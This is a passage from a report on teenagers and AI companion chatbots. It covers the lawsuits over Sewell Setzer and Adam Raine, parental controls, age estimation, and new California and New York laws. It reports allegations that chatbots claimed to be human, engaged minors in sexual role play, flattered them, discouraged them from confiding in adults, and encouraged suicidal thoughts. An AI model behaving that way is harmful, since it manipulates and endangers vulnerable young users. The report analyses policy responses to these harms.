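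The survey evidence on age is mixed. Younger teenagers trust AI companions more than older ones do, which supports the idea that immaturity makes people credulous. But signs of dependence on AI increase with age, from 25% of users aged 9 to 12 to 36% of those aged 16 and 17. This may be because older teenagers use AI more. The measure is also loose, because it counts anyone who would find it hard to go a month without AI, and many people would say the same about a search engine.

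Adults have come to serious harm too, including Stein-Erik Soelberg and several of the people whose families have sued OpenAI. Nearly all the experiments on overreliance and flattery had adult participants, so they show that adults are vulnerable but not whether teenagers are more so. To find out, researchers would need to give both groups the same chatbot and measure the same outcomes. They could not ethically expose distressed teenagers to replies they believed were dangerous, but they could compare safer designs, such as a less flattering style or an earlier suggestion to talk to a parent.

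## What companies and lawmakers changed for users under 18

Companies and lawmakers did not wait for researchers to establish whether chatbots harm teenagers. During 2025 the companies gave parents more control and closed some features to minors, and California passed its first law on companion chatbots. California and New York followed with much stricter laws in 2026. Most of these measures answer particular allegations in the lawsuits, so it is worth asking what each would have changed for Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine or Mathias Habib. (Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.)

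### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced controls for ChatGPT on 29 September, about a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over by email invitation, then set quiet hours and switch off voice mode, image generation or saved memories. They can also choose a restricted version with less content about topics such as dieting, sex and hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March 2025.

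The controls include alerts for parents. When OpenAI's software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Parents don't see the conversation. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI expects some false alarms.

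The alerts address one of the Raines' main complaints, that OpenAI's software kept flagging Adam's messages and nobody told his parents. But they reach only parents who have linked their accounts. A parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework helper has little reason to do that, so the controls are most likely to protect children whose parents are already worried. In Common Sense Media's 2026 audit, the alerts also often came late or not at all.

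Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody else, and some may stop asking if they think a parent will be alerted. Stopping would harm those who were getting good advice, but it would benefit those who were using the chatbot in place of someone who could help.

### Estimating who is under 18

Protections for minors don't help if a company thinks a child is an adult. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person uses it and what age they have given. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age to an outside company, for instance with a selfie.

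Any such system has to trade missed minors against misclassified adults. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical system for a chatbot with a million users, 100,000 of whom are minors. The first setting finds 90% of minors and misclassifies 5% of adults, while the more cautious one finds 97% of minors and misclassifies 15% of adults.

| Setting | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults treated as minors |
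|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Cautious | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 |

The cautious setting protects another 7,000 minors but restricts another 90,000 adults. Adults then make up more than half of the people in the teenage version. Each restricted adult must accept the restrictions or hand over a face scan or identity document, which someone could steal. The company also has to analyse every user's behaviour to estimate their age. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in September 2025 that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy, but thought it worthwhile.

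Age estimation might have helped Sewell, since Character.AI allegedly relied on the birthdate users entered. OpenAI would have learned nothing new about Adam from it, because ChatGPT had allegedly already stored his age in its memory.

### Character.AI and Meta restrict their characters

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November, and it limited those chats to two hours a day until then. These users could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories. If Character.AI had done this in 2023 and known Sewell's age, he could not have had the months-long relationship described in his mother's complaint. A ban also doesn't depend on software detecting a dangerous message. However, it takes away the practice in social skills that some teenagers value, and a new owner could reverse it.

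Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced a backlash in 2025 after a leak of its chatbot rules, which CalMatters reports had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. That August Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or romance with teenagers. In October it promised to let parents turn off its AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them until a new version was ready, though its general assistant remained available. Restricting only the characters would not have helped Adam or Mathias, who used a general-purpose chatbot.

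### California's SB 243, clause by clause

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the bill, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as mental health.

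The first clause requires a company to tell users clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them regardless. This addresses the allegation that Character.AI's characters insisted they were real, but the law doesn't prohibit characters from saying so between notices.

Companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Few will see a reminder, because OpenAI says teenagers rarely use ChatGPT for that long without a break. Even Adam, who allegedly used it for nearly four hours a day, would not have seen one on days when he spread that time over several sessions.

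Another clause requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It might not cover written sexual role play like that in Garcia's complaint.

The clause on suicide applies to users of all ages. To offer a companion chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish the details. The protocol must include referring people to crisis services. Referrals alone were evidently not enough for Adam, whose parents object mainly to ChatGPT's other replies. The protocol is meant to prevent such replies, but the law doesn't set a standard for how well it must work.

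Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in distress, detection improves, or the chatbot becomes more popular. It also leaves out cases where a chatbot should have made a referral and didn't.

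Finally, anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This may make some cases simpler than the ones against OpenAI, in which families have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its design is defective. Someone suing under SB 243 only has to show that the company broke the law and that this caused the injury, though causation would still be difficult to prove.

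### Why Newsom vetoed the stricter bill

Common Sense Media and another advocacy group, Tech Oversight, had turned against SB 243 after lawmakers weakened it, while a technology industry association that had opposed the bill came to support it. The two groups instead backed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations and offering therapy without a professional's supervision. The listed harms also included excessive sycophancy, which the bill defined as putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

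Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243. In his message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the harms "abhorrent" but wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such chatbots at all. He also argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to evaluate its output critically, and that they can't do this if the law keeps them away from it.

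His first argument has some force because a company can make a language model's harmful replies rare but can hardly ever rule them out. If a chatbot had ten million conversations with minors each month and failed in one of every 100,000, it would fail 100 times a month, and the company could foresee that. Industry opponents added that the same reply can be harmless to one child and harmful to another. A chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager who has an eating disorder but has not mentioned it. The opponents also doubted that a chatbot should always put accuracy first, for example when a seven-year-old asks about Santa.

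The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The bill's definition of a companion chatbot supports her, because it covered systems that simulated a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A company could apparently have avoided the law by giving minors a version without these features. Opponents thought the definition also covered general-purpose models, and a cautious company might have blocked minors rather than test the question in court.

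Newsom's argument about learning is weaker than it sounds, because access to chatbots alone doesn't seem to teach children that AI can make mistakes without detecting them. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom signed 12 other bills on children's online safety that day, including one that imposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, according to CalMatters.

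The law's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), replaces AB 1064's near-guarantee with a duty to take "reasonable measures". Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies that admit minors must try to prevent their chatbots from:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or disordered eating;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest in a child, or claiming a special understanding of them;
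- discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult;
- encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, or flattering them excessively.

The full list is longer. The items on romance and claiming to be human match allegations by Sewell's mother, and those on special understanding and confiding in adults match allegations by Adam's parents.

The default settings may matter more than the list because they don't depend on how a model interprets a conversation. A minor can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot is not allowed to remember earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so unlike with OpenAI's parental controls, a child whose parents do nothing gets the most protection. The daily limit would have cut Adam's alleged use roughly in half, though it would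 also have counted any time he spent on chemistry homework.

Adam might still have had the memory feature under this law, because a company may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls against the weakening of safeguards, such as limits on long exchanges. The law addresses the weakening that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, but leaves it to the company to show that its controls work.

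In an emergency, when a company finds a credible and imminent threat, the law requires it to notify a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. It can't choose notification if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. This rule is weaker than news reports suggest. Lecher writes that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but a company could comply by connecting Adam to a crisis line without telling his parents. A separate clause would require it to notify them, if practicable, only after he had seriously harmed himself.

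The law might have helped Mathias least. Its time limits would hardly have affected the few conversations his father describes, and a philosophical discussion could go on for a long time before the chatbot clearly encouraged suicidal thoughts.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders. The text does not delay the deletion, and ordinary California laws take effect on 1 January. If that date applies, minors will have neither the old reminders nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027.

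### New York bans a list of features

New York already required companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol and to remind users that they weren't talking to a human. In June 2026 its legislature passed S 9051, unanimously in the Assembly (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

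The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 types of feature that companies may not provide to minors, but it doesn't bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. It applies to nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including ChatGPT and Character.AI. Forbidden features include suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character and implying that it has a personal relationship with the user. Together, these restrictions come close to a ban on companionship. They would have ruled out Sewell's conversations with *Game of Thrones* characters, but they might also stop a student from practising French with a chatbot playing a baker.

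| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S 9051 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time limits for minors | Reminder every three hours | Two hours a day, by default | None |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions | No use of health or personal information from earlier sessions |
| Flattery | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Forbidden |
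| Parents can relax the rules | No | Yes, for default settings | No |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

New York's rules are simpler but vaguer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the line between ordinary responsiveness and forbidden behaviour is unclear. Telling a student that an essay is good could be flattery or accurate feedback. To avoid $25,000 penalties, companies may make their chatbots colder than necessary.

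The memory rule could have a worse side effect by keeping chatbots from recognizing warning signs that develop over time. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This would limit the intimacy that allegedly drew Adam in, but the most important warning sign in his case was a pattern over several months. California's memory rule exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's law has no such exemption. A company might argue that the rule doesn't cover monitoring software because it is separate from the chatbot's features, but the attorney general or a court may have to decide.

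### Washington and other countries

LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A year later, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Donald Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

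In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and the parent company of Character.AI. The FTC can use this kind of inquiry to obtain internal evidence that families otherwise have to seek through lawsuits. Opening one does not amount to an accusation or create rules.

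Other governments have used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, partly because it had no effective age checks, and later fined its maker €5 million. Since March 2026, industry codes under Australia's online safety law have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content away from minors, using age checks where necessary.

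### What the two sides disagree about

Child-safety groups and their critics disagree partly about who should bear the risk while chatbots' safety is uncertain. Common Sense Media wanted companies to show that a chatbot was safe before children could use it, as drug companies must for medicines. Newsom wrote of "a handful of disturbing instances" and worried about what teenagers would lose. The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody has shown how often companion chatbots harm teenagers or that they are safe. Requiring proof is easier to justify for a chatbot that plays a romantic partner than for one that explains algebra, because the possible harm is greater and a teenager gives up less by waiting.

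That makes the definition of a companion chatbot especially important. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover tutoring programs and accessibility tools that don't pose the dangers of companions. But a narrower definition can leave out dangerous products. McQue reports that Google has helped write chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies want rules that exempt some of their key products. Companies can offer lawmakers useful knowledge, and advocacy groups also help draft bills. However, an exemption for general-purpose assistants would cover the kind of chatbot Adam used, and his case suggests that a homework tool can become a companion even if nobody designed it as one.

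Privacy is another point of conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed the GUARD Act because age verification would require adults to identify themselves too. It also urged Newsom to veto the social media bill that he later signed alongside SB 1119, arguing it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". To protect privacy, New York requires companies to offer at least one way to prove age that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. Companies must generally delete the data immediately afterwards. California lets companies use an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. They can also avoid checking ages by giving everyone most of the protections meant for children.

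Families also lose some choice. California lets parents relax the time limits and memory settings, which allows them to use what they know about their child but relies on them to judge the risk. New York gives parents no such option, even for a 17-year-old who benefits from a chatbot remembering that they have an anxiety disorder.

Companies often complain that they have to follow different laws in different states. They could usually solve this by applying the strictest rule everywhere, but that doesn't work when two laws conflict, as California's and New York's may on memory. A federal law could remove the conflict, but it could also replace strong state protections with weak ones.

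Better evidence would help with most of these disputes, and SB 1119 should produce some. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, companies will have to assess its risks to children. By 2029 larger companies must also have an independent auditor check whether they follow the law. But the public will see only a summary of each audit, and the attorney general needs a reason to request the full report and must keep it confidential, so outside researchers may learn little about which protections work.
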